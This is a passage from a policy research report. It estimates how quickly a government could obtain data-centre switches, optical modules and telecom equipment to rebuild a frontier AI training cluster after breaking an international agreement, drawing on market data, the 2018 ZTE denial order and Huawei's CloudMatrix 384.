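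Lerner and Aragon expect lead times for general-purpose data-centre switches to be three to nine months until mid-2027, up from one to two months in mid-2025, and prices to be 15% to 40% above 2025 levels. Elsewhere in their guide, they give three to nine months as the increase, which would make the total wait four to eleven months. They explain that ordinary companies wait longer because makers are concentrating on AI networks and on their largest customers. AI buyers face shortages as well. In its report on the second quarter of 2026, Dell'Oro expected supply to limit sales of AI switches for at least another one to two years.

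Memory is also scarce. Morgan (2026), in *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking*, thinks that a good part of the recent growth in switch revenue comes from higher component prices, especially for parts that contain memory. So the number of switches sold has probably grown more slowly than revenue.

By August the pressure on supply had begun to ease, at least for Arista. Cooney (2026), in *Arista hits first $3B quarter as AI networking demand continues*, quotes its president, Todd Nightingale, on "significant improvements" in supply after six months of work, which included signing multi-year agreements with suppliers. Makers are delivering far more than before, but orders have grown even faster. Telecompaper's *Arista delivers 59% Q3 growth on higher product, services turnover* reports that Arista's product revenue in the third quarter was 66.9% higher than a year earlier. Lightwave's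 *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks* reports that Celestica's total revenue grew by 62% in the second quarter.

Buyers also faced long waits for switches in 2021 and 2022, when pandemic chip shortages delayed electronics of all kinds. In July 2022, Dell'Oro Group described the backlog of switch orders as unprecedented and expected supply to determine that year's sales (*800 Gbps Ports to Surpass 400 Gbps by 2025*). By 2025, the usual wait was down to one or two months, according to Lerner and Aragon.

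The present shortage comes mainly from much higher demand. In 2022 Dell'Oro forecast that data-centre switch sales over five years would approach $100 billion, or about $20 billion a year. IDC's figure for the first quarter of 2026 alone is half that yearly amount. As with transceivers, a halt to frontier training could free up supply, since Lerner and Aragon expect AI to account for more than half of spending on data-centre switches before 2027. The delay from withholding switches would therefore vary with the market. A delay of 12 months at the time governments signed the agreement might shrink to two months by the time one of them broke it.

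### One cluster in days of output

Published figures allow two rough estimates of how many suitable switches the industry ships. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Takes The Commanding Lead In Datacenter Ethernet Switching* estimates the total capacity of the Ethernet switches sold in the second quarter of 2025 at about 12,400 petabits a second. (The article's unit is exabits, which would be a thousand times too much for the 353.8 million ports it lists.) Switches with 800-gigabit ports provided 20.6% of this capacity. That comes to about 3.2 million ports, or 50,000 switches with 64 ports each.

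The other estimate starts from revenue. According to IDC, 800-gigabit switches made up 35.8% of data-centre switch sales in the first quarter of 2026, or about $3.6 billion. At the reseller price of $1,041 per port used earlier, this would buy 3.4 million ports, or about 54,000 switches. If customers paid twice as much per port, it would buy 27,000 switches.

| Network for 98,304 GPUs | Switches | Days of output at 50,000 a quarter | Days of output at 27,000 a quarter |
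|---|---|---|---|
| H100, full bandwidth | 3,840 | 7 | 13 |
| H100, 7:1 at the top | 2,524 | 5 | 9 |
| Blackwell, eight planes | 4,608 | 8 | 16 |
| Blackwell, four of the eight planes | 2,304 | 4 | 8 |

The modules for the full H100 design are only about a day and a half of world output, so switches are harder to replace. Both estimates are approximate, and production has probably risen since. Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026) reports rapid growth in the latest quarter, although some of that growth came from Ethernet switches for scale-up networks.

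Faster switches are also becoming available. DIGITIMES's *全球AI後端乙太網路交換器3Q26銷售額倍增 1.6T出貨破百萬埠* (2026) reports that shipments of 1.6-terabit ports for AI networks passed one million in the third quarter. A million such ports have about eight times the capacity of the switches in the H100 design. A switch with 64 of them can serve 256 ports at 400 gigabits, so by the formula 5N/k the design would need 1,920 switches instead of 3,840. The government would need modules and cables that split each 1.6-terabit port into four 400-gigabit ports.

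Buyers could also use older models. A 25.6-terabit switch has 64 ports at 400 gigabits each. Three layers of these switches, 5,120 in total, can connect 65,536 GPUs at full bandwidth. That cluster would be a third smaller than the example but four times the size of the one Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The Next Platform estimated that in mid-2025, switches with 200- and 400-gigabit ports provided more than twice as much new capacity as those with 800-gigabit ports.

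### Jumping the queue

Most of a 52-week lead time is spent waiting behind other customers. Making an advanced chip from a blank wafer takes about three to four months, and packaging and testing add a few weeks. Assembling a switch from finished parts takes days. Even if every supplier served a government first, it would therefore wait perhaps five months for switches whose chips had to be made from blank wafers. If finished switches were available, it would wait only for delivery.

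The cluster's owner could get switches by paying more than other customers. The switches for the H100 design cost about $287 million at reseller prices, so even a large premium would be small next to the price of the servers. As with modules, the owner may also have switches on order already. Fierce Network reports that Microsoft and Meta each provide at least a tenth of Arista's revenue. A tenth of Arista's second-quarter revenue was about $304 million, so each probably buys roughly one such network's worth of equipment from Arista every quarter.

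A government can also order companies on its territory to serve it first, or take the equipment and pay compensation. In 2020, President Trump used the Defense Production Act to order General Motors to prioritize government contracts for ventilators. Switches would be easier to obtain than ventilators were, because the factories already make switches.

At the end of June 2026, Arista held $1.7 billion of finished goods, valued at cost, or about $1.1 billion excluding $616 million of inventory for evaluation. Arista's products cost it about 40% of their selling price, so the switches for the H100 design would be valued at roughly $115 million in its inventory. If a ninth of the $1.1 billion were suitable switches, Arista could supply the whole cluster from stock. It also expected to receive another $9.4 billion of finished goods and components within a year, an average of $180 million a week,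 under purchase orders it could not cancel.

Some of this stock may be in other countries, since contract manufacturers do most of the assembly. The US government could still put pressure on Arista, but it couldn't simply collect goods held abroad. A government without a large switch maker at home would have even less to requisition from companies, and would have to rely more on equipment its data centres already use.

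### Taking switches from working data centres

Lerner and Aragon estimate that 100,000 organisations have data-centre switches across 400,000 sites. Most of these switches are too slow for a frontier cluster, because ordinary data centres mainly use 25- or 100-gigabit ports. Lightwave's *Data Center Ethernet switch market reached $20B and 100M ports in 2024* (2025) reports that makers shipped over 100 million ports in 2024, but that 400- and 800-gigabit ports brought in only a third of the revenue.

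The number of suitable switches is still large. If makers shipped between 27,000 and 50,000 800-gigabit-class switches every quarter from the second quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, about 160,000 to 300,000 have gone into use in that time alone. Most are in the scale-out networks of AI clusters, and the agreement would put many of those under seal. The rest are in front-end networks. In July 2025 Dell'Oro Group forecast that front-end networks would receive nearly 90 million ports of 800 gigabits or faster over five years, and AI networks more than three times as many. If recent shipments were split in the same proportion, just under a quarter went to front-end networks, which now contain about 40,000 to 75,000 suitable switches, or 10 to 20 times the number the cluster needs.

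The data centres might keep running without some of these switches. In a network of leaf and spine switches, traffic can usually take another route when a spine switch is missing. A government could therefore take a few spine switches from each of many sites and leave services running on less bandwidth. This would be harder at busy sites, and engineers would have to decide which switches each site could spare.

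The switches could also come with their transceivers, so the government would have to find only the 98,304 modules for the network cards. But some ports would contain copper cables, and some modules would have the wrong reach or need a different kind of fibre.

Smaller AI clusters are another source of switches if the agreement leaves their networks in place. A two-layer cluster of 8,192 GPUs uses 192 switches, so twenty such clusters would provide enough for the example cluster. Their 163,840 GPUs would lose their connections through these switches, but many could keep serving models in small groups. Some of the new Ethernet switches in scale-up networks might also work, although removing them would break up the groups of accelerators that serve users.

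Lerner and Aragon advise companies to build separate networks for AI rather than reuse existing switching capacity, because they are concerned about performance. A government that moved used switches into a separate scale-out network would avoid sharing them with other traffic. But it might still end up with a mix of models and software versions, and the wrong software version slowed one of Meta's clusters.

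Disconnecting a switch and removing it from the rack might take an hour. At that rate, 500 technicians already at the right sites could remove all 3,840 in less than a day of work. Finding suitable models, planning around the lost capacity and transporting the equipment would take longer, perhaps one to three weeks in total for a government with good access to its country's data centres. The United States is best placed to do this because its companies have bought so much of the equipment, and the country accounted for 76% of Arista's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. A country with one large AI cluster and few other modern data centres might not have enough switches to take and would have to buy them abroad.

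## Telecom equipment as a substitute

A country with few modern data centres still has a national telecommunications network, which also uses optical modules and large machines that forward data. Some of this equipment would work in a training cluster, but telecom companies, or carriers, own far less of it than a large cluster needs. The equipment is much better suited to connecting clusters in different places.

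### How carrier equipment differs

A carrier's core routers connect the cities it serves. Like a switch, a router forwards packets, but it also keeps a table of about a million internet routes and gives some customers' traffic priority over others'.

A telecom router also needs much more memory for waiting packets, because its links are so long. On Meta's network, a message and its reply took about 22 microseconds. A 400-gigabit link carries 1.1 megabytes in that time, so a sender transmits roughly that much data before it can react to a growing queue. Light travels through fibre at about 208,000 kilometres a second (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, *Multi-Datacenter Training*, 2024), so a round trip over a 1,000-kilometre link takes 9.6 milliseconds, and the same calculation gives 480 megabytes. Broadcom's Jericho 2 router chip has 8 gigabytes of memory for such queues and serves 12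 ports at 400 gigabits, while the same company's Tomahawk 5 switch chip has about 165 megabytes for 128 such ports. Jericho 2 is four years older, which explains part of the difference, but a router port still tends to cost several times as much as a switch port of the same speed and to use more power.

The optics also differ. An ordinary data-centre module sends light at four brightness levels, so each pulse carries two bits. Carriers use coherent modules, which also shift the timing of the light waves and send separate signals in two polarisations (directions in which the waves vibrate). Patel and colleagues explain that a typical coherent module fits eight bits into each pulse this way. It needs a more complex signal processor and an expensive laser that can be tuned to an exact colour. Up to 64 modules, each using its own colour, can share one pair of fibres and together carry about 25.6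 terabits a second.

Coherent modules also reach much further. Cignal AI's *Introducing the Pluggable Applications Forecast* (2026) gives a range of up to 120 kilometres for the basic 400-gigabit type, called 400ZR, and 1,000 kilometres for a stronger version. This reach is wasted inside a data centre, where most links are shorter than 2 kilometres. Cignal AI's *800G Coherent Pluggable Shipments to Exceed $1B Revenue in 2026* (2025) forecast shipments of just over 200,000 coherent modules at 800 gigabits, which implies a price of roughly $5,000 each, almost six times the reseller price of a short-range module. Coherent modules also draw about 25 to 30 watts, compared with about 15 for short-range modules, and their error correction typically adds a few microseconds to each link.

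### Where the two overlap

Many coherent modules fit the same sockets as data-centre modules. Slides by Cisco (2025) list its 400-gigabit coherent modules for use in both its carrier routers and its Nexus 9000 data-centre switches. However, a network card may be unable to power or cool a coherent module.

Routers and AI switches can also share chips. Cisco uses its Silicon One family in both. Arista uses Broadcom's Jericho family in its 7800 modular switch, which it sells to carriers and which Meta used in its Llama 3 cluster. AT&T runs much of its core network on Jericho-based boxes with DriveNets software, and DriveNets offers a similar system for AI clusters.

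A modular machine like this has a large frame, or chassis, with slots for cards full of ports. The biggest Arista 7800 chassis holds 576 ports at 400 gigabits per second. With so many ports per machine, two layers of switches are enough for the 98,304-GPU example cluster. Each GPU then needs two ports on the lower layer and one on the upper. The total is 294,912 ports, which would fill 512 of these chassis.

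### Counting a carrier's ports

Carriers rarely publish how many ports their core routers have, but their traffic allows a rough estimate. A national carrier with 20 million broadband customers, each using 4 megabits a second at the busiest time of day, would carry 80 terabits a second. If that traffic passes through three core routers on average, entering and leaving each one through a port, the carrier would need 480 terabits a second of port capacity. Carriers also leave room for growth and broken links, so if they use only 40% of capacity, the total rises to 1,200 terabits a second, or 3,000 ports at 400 gigabits.

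That is about 1% of the ports the cluster needs if it uses large chassis, and 0.6% of the 491,520 switch ports in the full H100 design. At three ports per GPU, the carrier's whole core could connect about 1,000 GPUs.

The estimate could easily be several times too low or too high. It leaves out rival carriers and the routers closer to customers, which would add ports. It could also be too high, because much video comes from local servers and never crosses the core, and many carrier ports are slower than 400 gigabits a second. The fastest dedicated line that the Korean carrier KT sold was about 100 gigabits a second until it introduced 400 and 800 gigabit lines for AI data centres, according to IEEE ComSoc's *KT's 800 Gbps "AI-Dedicated Lines" for AI Data-Center Interconnects*. But even ten times the estimated number of ports would connect only about 10,000 GPUs, fewer than Meta used for Llama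 3.1 405B.

### Training across several sites

AI developers already train models over long-distance links, mainly because a single site can't get enough power. Patel and colleagues report that Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra across multiple data centres. Google's software divides a training run among campuses in the same region and keeps all copies of the model synchronised. In 2024 Google was expanding three sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, about 15 miles apart, and a fourth about 50 miles away.

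Microsoft has joined sites much further apart, using a dedicated optical network to connect its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta. They are roughly 700 miles from each other, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Microsoft still built a complete scale-out network inside each data centre. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) describes two layers of Ethernet switches that give every GPU an 800-gigabit connection, and a two-storey building that keeps the cables short.

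Microsoft needs both kinds of network because of distance. A round trip over 700 miles of fibre takes at least 11 milliseconds, about 500 times as long as on Meta's network. A training step can involve hundreds of exchanges between GPUs. If 300 exchanges each had to wait for one round trip, the delay would add more than three seconds to a step that took Meta about six. Over 30 kilometres, it would add less than a tenth of a second. GII Research's *Petabits per Rack* summarises a consistent result from the Japanese carrier KDDI, which found that training across 30 kilometres took about as long as training at one site.

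Developers can avoid most of the delay by keeping the frequent exchanges within each site and sending only gradients between sites. They can also save a great deal of bandwidth by having each site add up the gradients from all its copies of the model and send only the total. For Llama 3.1 405B, that total is 812 gigabytes per step, the same as for a single copy, however many GPUs the site has.

Suppose a government had twelve sites with 8,192 GPUs each, the same number of GPUs as the example cluster, and all twelve still had their internal networks. If the sites passed their totals around a ring, each would send about 1.5 terabytes per step. To finish in a tenth of Meta's 6.2-second step, they would need 24 links at 800 gigabits between each pair of neighbouring sites, or 288 links and 576 coherent modules in total. With 400-gigabit modules, they would need 1,152. The hypothetical carrier's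 3,000 ports, which could connect only 1,000 GPUs inside a building, would be more than enough to join all twelve sites. Kimi K3 has about seven times as many parameters as Llama, so it would need about 4,000 modules at 800 gigabits for steps of the same length.

Telecom equipment would therefore help a government most if inspectors left large parts of each cluster connected. If an agreement stripped only the largest clusters and left those of 8,192 GPUs intact, a few hundred or a few thousand long-distance modules could undo much of its effect. If inspectors separated every 72-GPU rack, each rack would have to exchange as much data as a whole site does in this example, and the same method would take more than 70,000 modules. Since the racks stand side by side, cheap short-range modules would then be the better choice.

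The government might be able to link its sites without taking anything from carriers. Cignal AI estimates that cloud and data-centre companies spent about $1.7 billion on coherent pluggable modules in 2025, while carriers spent $293 million. Meta began its first large deployment of 800-gigabit coherent modules in early 2026, according to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026). The links between an American company's data centres may already be fast enough, so an agreement that left mid-sized clusters intact would have to limit those links too.

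### Few modules and long waits

The supply of coherent modules is far too small to replace the links inside a large cluster. Dell'Oro Group forecasts shipments of well over five million in five years, an average of more than a million a year, according to Digitalisation World's *Large scale AI clusters to fuel more growth*. Makers of data-centre modules shipped almost 20 million in the first quarter of 2026.

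The example cluster would also need more coherent modules than ordinary ones, because a coherent module can't serve two separate links as a twin-port module does. With one module at each end of every link, the H100 design would need 589,824 instead of 344,064. Acacia's *Expands Coherent Pluggable Portfolio with New Bright QSFP28 100ZR Module* reports that the company, a Cisco subsidiary and the market leader, had shipped about 750,000 coherent ports at 400 gigabits by March 2026. One cluster would need nearly four-fifths of that number. The world's carriers together couldn't supply enough from their 2025 purchases, because even at $1,000 per module, a low price for coherent optics, the $293 million they spent would have bought fewer than 300,000.

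New telecom equipment takes longer to arrive than the parts it would replace. The carrier RETN reported in November 2026 that typical lead times for optical networking equipment had grown from about three months to between 12 and 15 months, and that some orders took 18 months or more (EconoTimes, *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%*, 2026). Ordinary data-centre switches, by comparison, take about three to nine months. IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro*, a summary of that research firm's figures for the third quarter of 2026, reports that sales of optical transport equipment rose 24% in a year and that large makers are quoting delivery dates as late as 2028.

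There may be little finished equipment in warehouses for a government to seize. 鲍's *Ciena电话会：业绩狂飙40%* reports that Ciena, a large American equipment maker, had $7.7 billion in unfilled orders in mid-2026, almost five times its quarterly revenue. Ciena's customers stockpiled equipment during the pandemic and then cancelled or postponed orders, but its executives said customers are now installing equipment as soon as it arrives. A government in a hurry would therefore have to take equipment that carriers are using.

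### The cost of stripping a national network

The Rogers outage of July 2022 gives some idea of what losing core routers would mean. A configuration error overloaded the core routers of Rogers, one of Canada's largest carriers, and more than 12 million customers lost service, many for about a day. Debit card payments failed across the country, and many people could not call emergency services. Rogers still had its routers and could restart them, whereas a carrier that had given its routers to a training cluster would have to wait for new ones.

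A government could take only part of the network. In the earlier example, the carrier's routers run at 40% of capacity at peak, so in principle it could give up half its ports and still carry all its traffic. But that would provide enough ports for only about 500 GPUs, and a single cable cut could then overload the remaining links. Customers also want more protection against such failures. RETN reports that they used to be satisfied with two separate long-distance routes but now expect four or more (CBINEWS, *AI建设潮推高光网络设备价格，交付周期最长拖到18个月*, 2026).

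At current lead times, the carrier would have to run a weakened network for a year or more, much longer than a 60-day training run. The government would also weaken its own communications while other governments were deciding how to respond to the broken agreement.

China might be able to replace the equipment sooner. Huawei and ZTE were among the five largest makers of optical transport equipment in 2025, according to Dell'Oro Group. Cignal AI's *Coherent Pluggable Revenue Approaches $2 Billion in 2025* (2026) reports that Chinese demand fell by 10% that year, to its lowest level since 2018. The two companies could give domestic carriers priority, but only while they had the chips to keep producing.

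## ZTE in 2018: a network equipment maker cut off from American parts

ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecom equipment, lost its supply of American chips and other parts in April 2018. Its main operations stopped within four weeks, although network equipment was plentiful worldwide. Its suppliers had the parts but were not allowed to sell them to ZTE, so its problem was different from the long waits of 2026.

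### The denial order

ZTE had shipped American equipment to Iran and North Korea in violation of US sanctions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first cut off ZTE's supplies in March 2016 but relented after three weeks. A year later ZTE admitted 380 violations and paid $892 million. Under the settlement, BIS also imposed a seven-year "denial order", a ban on trading in American goods, but suspended it as long as ZTE kept to the terms.

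ZTE did not keep to the terms of its settlement. It told the US government that it had disciplined or would discipline 39 employees, but nearly all of them received their full bonuses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order*, signed on 15 April 2018, quotes ZTE's defence, in which the company asked why it would risk a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid sending letters of reprimand. BIS rejected this defence and activated the order, which was to run until March 2025.

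The order barred ZTE from buying, using or selling any item exported from the United States under US export rules. Nobody in any country could pass such items on to ZTE, or install, maintain, repair or test the ones it already had. The law firm Wiley noted in *Commerce Suspends Export Privileges of Chinese Telecom Giant ZTE* (2018) that the ban covered even common off-the-shelf components and commercial software. The performance-based controls on AI chips are much narrower.

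### Production stops after 24 days

On 9 May, ZTE told investors in its *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) that its "major operating activities" had ceased but that it still had sufficient cash. According to a Bloomberg report published by TechCentral, *ZTE in crisis as US ban threatens to sink firm* (2018), the company had essentially run out of inventory, and all three of its divisions, which sold network gear, consumer devices and business systems, had almost stopped selling.

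Analysts had expected this. Two days after the order, The Star (2018) reported an estimate by the brokerage CICC that ZTE had one to two months of stock. Asia Times (2018) cites a similar estimate, based on ZTE's annual report, that the company had about one month of chips, or two months including those held by its agents.

ZTE had once held a larger stock of components. Cignal AI wrote in April 2018 that Chinese equipment makers had stockpiled components after the 2016 ban, while ZTE was negotiating with the US government. Some people at ZTE believed that Huawei, its larger rival, was buying as many components as it could to keep them from ZTE. After the 2017 settlement, both companies thought the danger was over and stopped stockpiling.

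ZTE held about as much inventory during the ban as before it, which complicates the story that it ran out of stock. ZTE's *Annual Report 2017* values its inventory at the end of that year at 26.2 billion yuan, equal to about five months of spending on raw materials. Its *2018 Interim Report Summary and Results Announcement* (2018) gives a figure of 26.3 billion yuan for the end of June 2018, when the ban was still in force. These totals include finished products and parts from every country, so ZTE could have run out of essential American chips while still holding plenty of other stock. But the order also barred ZTE from using or selling American items it already owned, and ZTE had good reason to comply because it wanted the ban lifted. A government that had openly broken an agreement could use the items it had in stock.

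### The parts ZTE could not replace

The bank Nomura estimated that American parts made up only 10% to 15% of ZTE's production costs, The Star reports. ZTE's operating costs in 2017 were 75 billion yuan, so the parts cost roughly 7.5 to 11 billion yuan a year. Without them, ZTE could not run a business with revenue of 108.8 billion yuan.

Buying from many suppliers did not protect ZTE, because the order cut off every American supplier on the same day. Its largest supplier accounted for 5.5% of its purchases in 2017, and the top five together for 18.3%. Spreading purchases this widely would have helped if one factory had burned down or one supplier had gone bankrupt.

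Some of the missing parts had no maker outside the United States. Lightwave's *What's next for ZTE, and optical suppliers, after ban?* (2018) collects the views of Cignal AI and the research firm LightCounting on where ZTE might look for other parts.

| Part | Possible source outside the United States in 2018 | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength-selective switches, which steer single colours of light between fibres | None | |
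| Tunable lasers for long-distance links | None | |
| Signal processors for coherent modules | NEL in Japan; Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon | Japanese firms were holding back; HiSilicon's parent was ZTE's main rival |
| 100-gigabit Ethernet modules | Chinese and Japanese makers | Many or all of the modules contained American parts |
| Control processors and reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) for network equipment | None | |
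| Software for network equipment | None | |

The parts in the first three rows are for long-distance networks, and a training cluster inside one building needs none of them. The parts in the last three rows matter for a cluster too. A switch needs a control processor and software as well as a switch chip, and Cignal AI saw no way for ZTE to obtain what it needed to build switches or routers. LightCounting listed Broadcom and Intel among the American suppliers of related chips.

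The ban applied to American components even inside Ethernet modules assembled in China, so ZTE could not count on the Chinese firms that already assembled these modules. Cignal AI argued that the ban also covered chips that a Chinese company had designed with American software.

Japanese suppliers could have filled some of the gaps, and their government had not told them to stop. But all of Cignal AI's contacts in Japan said their companies would not supply ZTE until the trade ministry gave guidance. Cignal AI also thought a large black market was unlikely, because even companies in China did not want to provoke the US government.

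### A shortage and a denial

In a shortage, a buyer can get ahead by paying more, using existing contracts or, if it is a government, ordering suppliers to serve it first. None of these methods works when suppliers are banned from selling to the buyer. ZTE had 33 billion yuan in cash at the start of 2018, but under the ban no American supplier could legally accept it.

Suppliers' losses in April 2018 confirm that the parts withheld from ZTE existed. NeoPhotonics, an American maker of optical components, had about $1.5 million of products ready for ZTE and planned to write them off, according to Lightwave. Shares of Acacia, which had earned just under a third of its 2017 revenue from ZTE, fell 35%, according to a Reuters article carried by Lincoln Daily News. In 2026, by contrast, makers of lasers and switches have more orders than they can fill.

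ZTE's customers were in a much better position than ZTE. ZTE supplied a third of China's optical transport equipment, the machines that carry data between cities, but Chinese carriers could buy the same kind of equipment from Huawei or FiberHome. Cignal AI expected those two companies to take over ZTE's business in China after about 12 months of adjustment. Replacing such a large supplier would have taken time, but a carrier that urgently needed a few machines could have bought them elsewhere.

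If a government that has to refit a cluster can buy or seize finished switches and modules, it resembles the carriers, and one manufacturer's loss of chips hardly matters to it. If other governments have cut it off from finished equipment as well, it depends on its own factories, which may run short of parts as ZTE did.

### How the ban ended

ZTE regained access to American parts through a deal with the US government rather than by finding other parts. On 13 May President Trump wrote that he and President Xi were working on a way to get the company back into business, and the Commerce Department reached the deal in early June, according to the Benton Institute's *Commerce Dept Lifts Ban on US Suppliers Selling to Chinese Firm ZTE*. Trump's trade adviser, Peter Navarro, later called the lifting of the ban a goodwill gesture to Xi.

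The *Superseding Settlement Agreement* with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required ZTE to pay another $1 billion, place $400 million in escrow, replace its entire board and dismiss its senior leadership. ZTE also had to pay for a compliance coordinator for ten years, chosen by BIS and given access to the company's staff and records. BIS ended the ban on 13 July, 89 days after imposing it. The settlement included a new suspended denial order, which BIS can activate until June 2028 if ZTE violates the terms.

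Once the parts were available again, ZTE recovered quickly. Its new chairman told shareholders in late August that business had resumed, according to *Embattled ZTE Is Back on Track, But Its Core Problem Remains* (Barrett, 2018). The core problem in the title is that ZTE still depended on the same American suppliers. Revenue in the first half of 2018 was 27% lower than a year earlier. For the whole year it was 85.5 billion yuan, down 21%, and ZTE (2019) expected to return to profit in the first quarter of 2019.

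Cignal AI had predicted that ZTE would not last a year without American technology. That forecast assumed a permanent ban, so the outcome neither confirms nor refutes it. The three-month ban showed how fast production can stop, but it was far too short to show how long a manufacturer needs to redesign its products.

### What a government could do that ZTE could not

ZTE was trying to regain access to the American market, so it obeyed the order even where that stopped its own factories. It also had no power over its rivals, but the Chinese government could have ordered HiSilicon to sell ZTE signal processors or Huawei to share its stockpiles. The government could do the same today for a company refitting a cluster. Any firm that complied might then face a denial order itself, a serious threat to module makers that earn most of their revenue abroad.

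The amount of equipment matters even more. ZTE needed a continuous supply of parts for a whole business. Its sales to carriers alone came to 63.8 billion yuan in 2017, or about $800 million a month. The network for the 98,304-GPU example cluster costs about $573 million at reseller prices. This compares only scale, since most of what ZTE sold was different from AI switches. A manufacturer like ZTE with only a month of parts in stock would be close to shutting down, but those parts might be enough to equip one large cluster.

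If other governments cut off components only after a government broke an agreement, they might therefore be too late to stop the first cluster, as with a cut-off of lasers to module makers. To delay that cluster, they would have to limit stocks of components before any breakout, which would mean inspecting warehouses as well as factories.

In other respects ZTE had it easier than a government that had broken an agreement would. Only the United States had imposed a ban, and Japanese firms held back voluntarily. If an agreement committed Japan, Taiwan and European countries to join a ban, few alternative suppliers would be left. But Washington lifted its ban on ZTE after three months for the sake of relations with Beijing, and a government that had broken an agreement could try to bargain in the same way. The other parties could rely on a denial only while all of them were willing to maintain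 it.

### Chinese optics since 2018

China was trying to reduce this dependence before the ban. In December 2017 its industry ministry published a five-year plan to develop a domestic optical chip industry, according to Fortune (2018). In April 2018 Lightwave described the effort as still in its early stages.

The greatest change has been in finished modules. In 2018 ZTE bought 100-gigabit Ethernet modules from the American firms Lumentum and Oclaro. By 2025 the Chinese firm InnoLight alone had over 40% of the world market for 800-gigabit modules, according to *From optical modules to chips* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xinhua also reports that delivery times have fallen from 12 weeks to eight or fewer. ZTE held a stake in an investment fund that owned 2.3% of Eoptolink, another Chinese module maker, at the end of 2017.

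As a result, American policy has shifted from refusing to sell parts to a Chinese manufacturer in 2018 to considering, in 2026, whether to ban imports of finished Chinese modules. DIGITIMES's *Why China's AI optical-module dominance is Washington's next target* (2026) describes optical links as the next supply chain to come under scrutiny, after AI processors and their memory. An import ban would not deprive a Chinese cluster of modules, and might even leave more of them for use in China.

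Less has changed inside the modules. InnoLight still buys its fastest electrical chips mainly from abroad, so LightCounting's 2018 warning about American parts in Chinese modules still applies to the fastest modules. Progress on lasers and other optical chips has also been slower than investors hoped. TMTPost's *FCC阴影下，中国光芯片的生死竞速*, published in October 2026, attributes this to difficult manufacturing, limited capacity and slow improvement in yields, the share of chips that are usable.

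Chinese module makers would thus have a weakness similar to ZTE's if the United States cut off their components, but they have had more warning. InnoLight is setting aside money for strategic stocks of chips, a precaution ZTE had abandoned before it was cut off. Switches depend on a different set of chips, and ZTE regained its American supplies before it had to try building switches without them. Huawei, which came under American restrictions in 2019, has had to develop its own switch chips.

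## Huawei's CloudMatrix 384: a cluster built around domestic parts

ZTE regained its American suppliers after three months, but Huawei has never regained full access, so since 2019 it has had to find other parts or design its own. In March 2025 it began delivering the CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 of its Ascend accelerators into one machine using Huawei's own network protocol and nearly 7,000 optical modules. The system is good evidence of how much cluster networking China could supply if other countries stopped selling to it.

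### From stockpiles to new designs

In May 2019 BIS added Huawei to its Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell the company American goods. Huawei could still order chips of its own design from TSMC in Taiwan. BIS cut off this supply in 2020, first for chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American tools or software, and then for almost any chip that depended on such tools. TSMC stopped deliveries in mid-September 2020.

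Huawei used those months to build up stocks. Its inventories rose from 97 billion yuan at the end of 2018 to 167 billion a year later, according to its annual accounts. The stocks gave engineers time to change the products. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2023 that the company had replaced more than 13,000 components with Chinese ones and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards in three years.

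Huawei could not use the most advanced chip factories, so it decided to build AI computing systems by connecting larger numbers of weaker chips. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, said in his speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025) that the company began research on UnifiedBus, the protocol that links the accelerators, in 2019. The first systems reached customers about six years later. No government could wait that long for replacement parts after breaking an agreement, but China has already done this work.

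### Eighteen modules per accelerator

Huawei's paper *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes 48 servers in 12 racks. Each server has eight accelerators, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips. Another four racks hold a second layer of 112 switch chips, in seven groups of 16. Each of a server's seven switch chips connects to all 16 chips in one group, so there are 48 × 7 × 16 = 5,376 links between the two layers.

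These links form the scale-up network, which does the same job as NVLink in an Nvidia rack. Two accelerators in different servers can exchange data at over 97% of the speed available within one server, with less than a microsecond of extra delay. A separate scale-out network uses RoCE, the Ethernet standard that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, to connect the accelerators to other CloudMatrix systems. A third network handles storage, management and users' requests.

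Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, count 6,912 optical modules, each running at 400 gigabits a second. BestHub, which summarises their firm's research, assigns 1,536 of these to the scale-out network. That leaves 5,376 for the scale-up network, exactly one per link. Since every link has two ends, each module must serve two links of about 200 gigabits. Therefore

modules per accelerator = 5,376/384 + 1,536/384 = 14 + 4 = 18.

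Nvidia's NVL72 needs no modules for its scale-up network, which runs over copper. The multi-plane Blackwell design described earlier needs four modules per GPU for its scale-out network.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic (10¹⁵ operations a second) | 300 | about 180 |
| Scale-up modules per accelerator | 14 | 0 |
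| Scale-out modules per accelerator | 4 | 4 |
| Total modules | 6,912 | 288 |
| Power | about 500 kW | about 120 kW |

The Huawei system has 24 times as many modules as the Nvidia one but only about 1.7 times the computing speed, so it uses about 14 times as many modules for the same amount of computation. Nvidia's modules are twice as fast, so the difference in network capacity is only about sevenfold.

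Each Ascend 910C is about a third as fast as a Blackwell GPU, and Huawei made up for this by connecting more than five times as many chips. Nvidia announced a similar design in 2022, which would have linked 256 H100s optically, but Patel and colleagues report that it never went into production because all the transceivers made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei accepted the cost and the power use. It says it dealt with the unreliability through faster fault detection and redesigned optical parts, which Xu credits with making the links 100 times more reliable.

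The system uses about 2.5 times as much power per operation as the NVL72. Patel and colleagues think this matters little in China, which has plenty of electricity but is short of advanced chips. They consider Huawei's scale-up network a generation ahead of Nvidia's. Tang and Tran (2026) are less impressed with Ascend systems as a whole. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, they write that analysts generally still favour Nvidia's H200 for cluster networking, software and power efficiency, although the gap is smaller when Chinese developers tune all the parts to work together.

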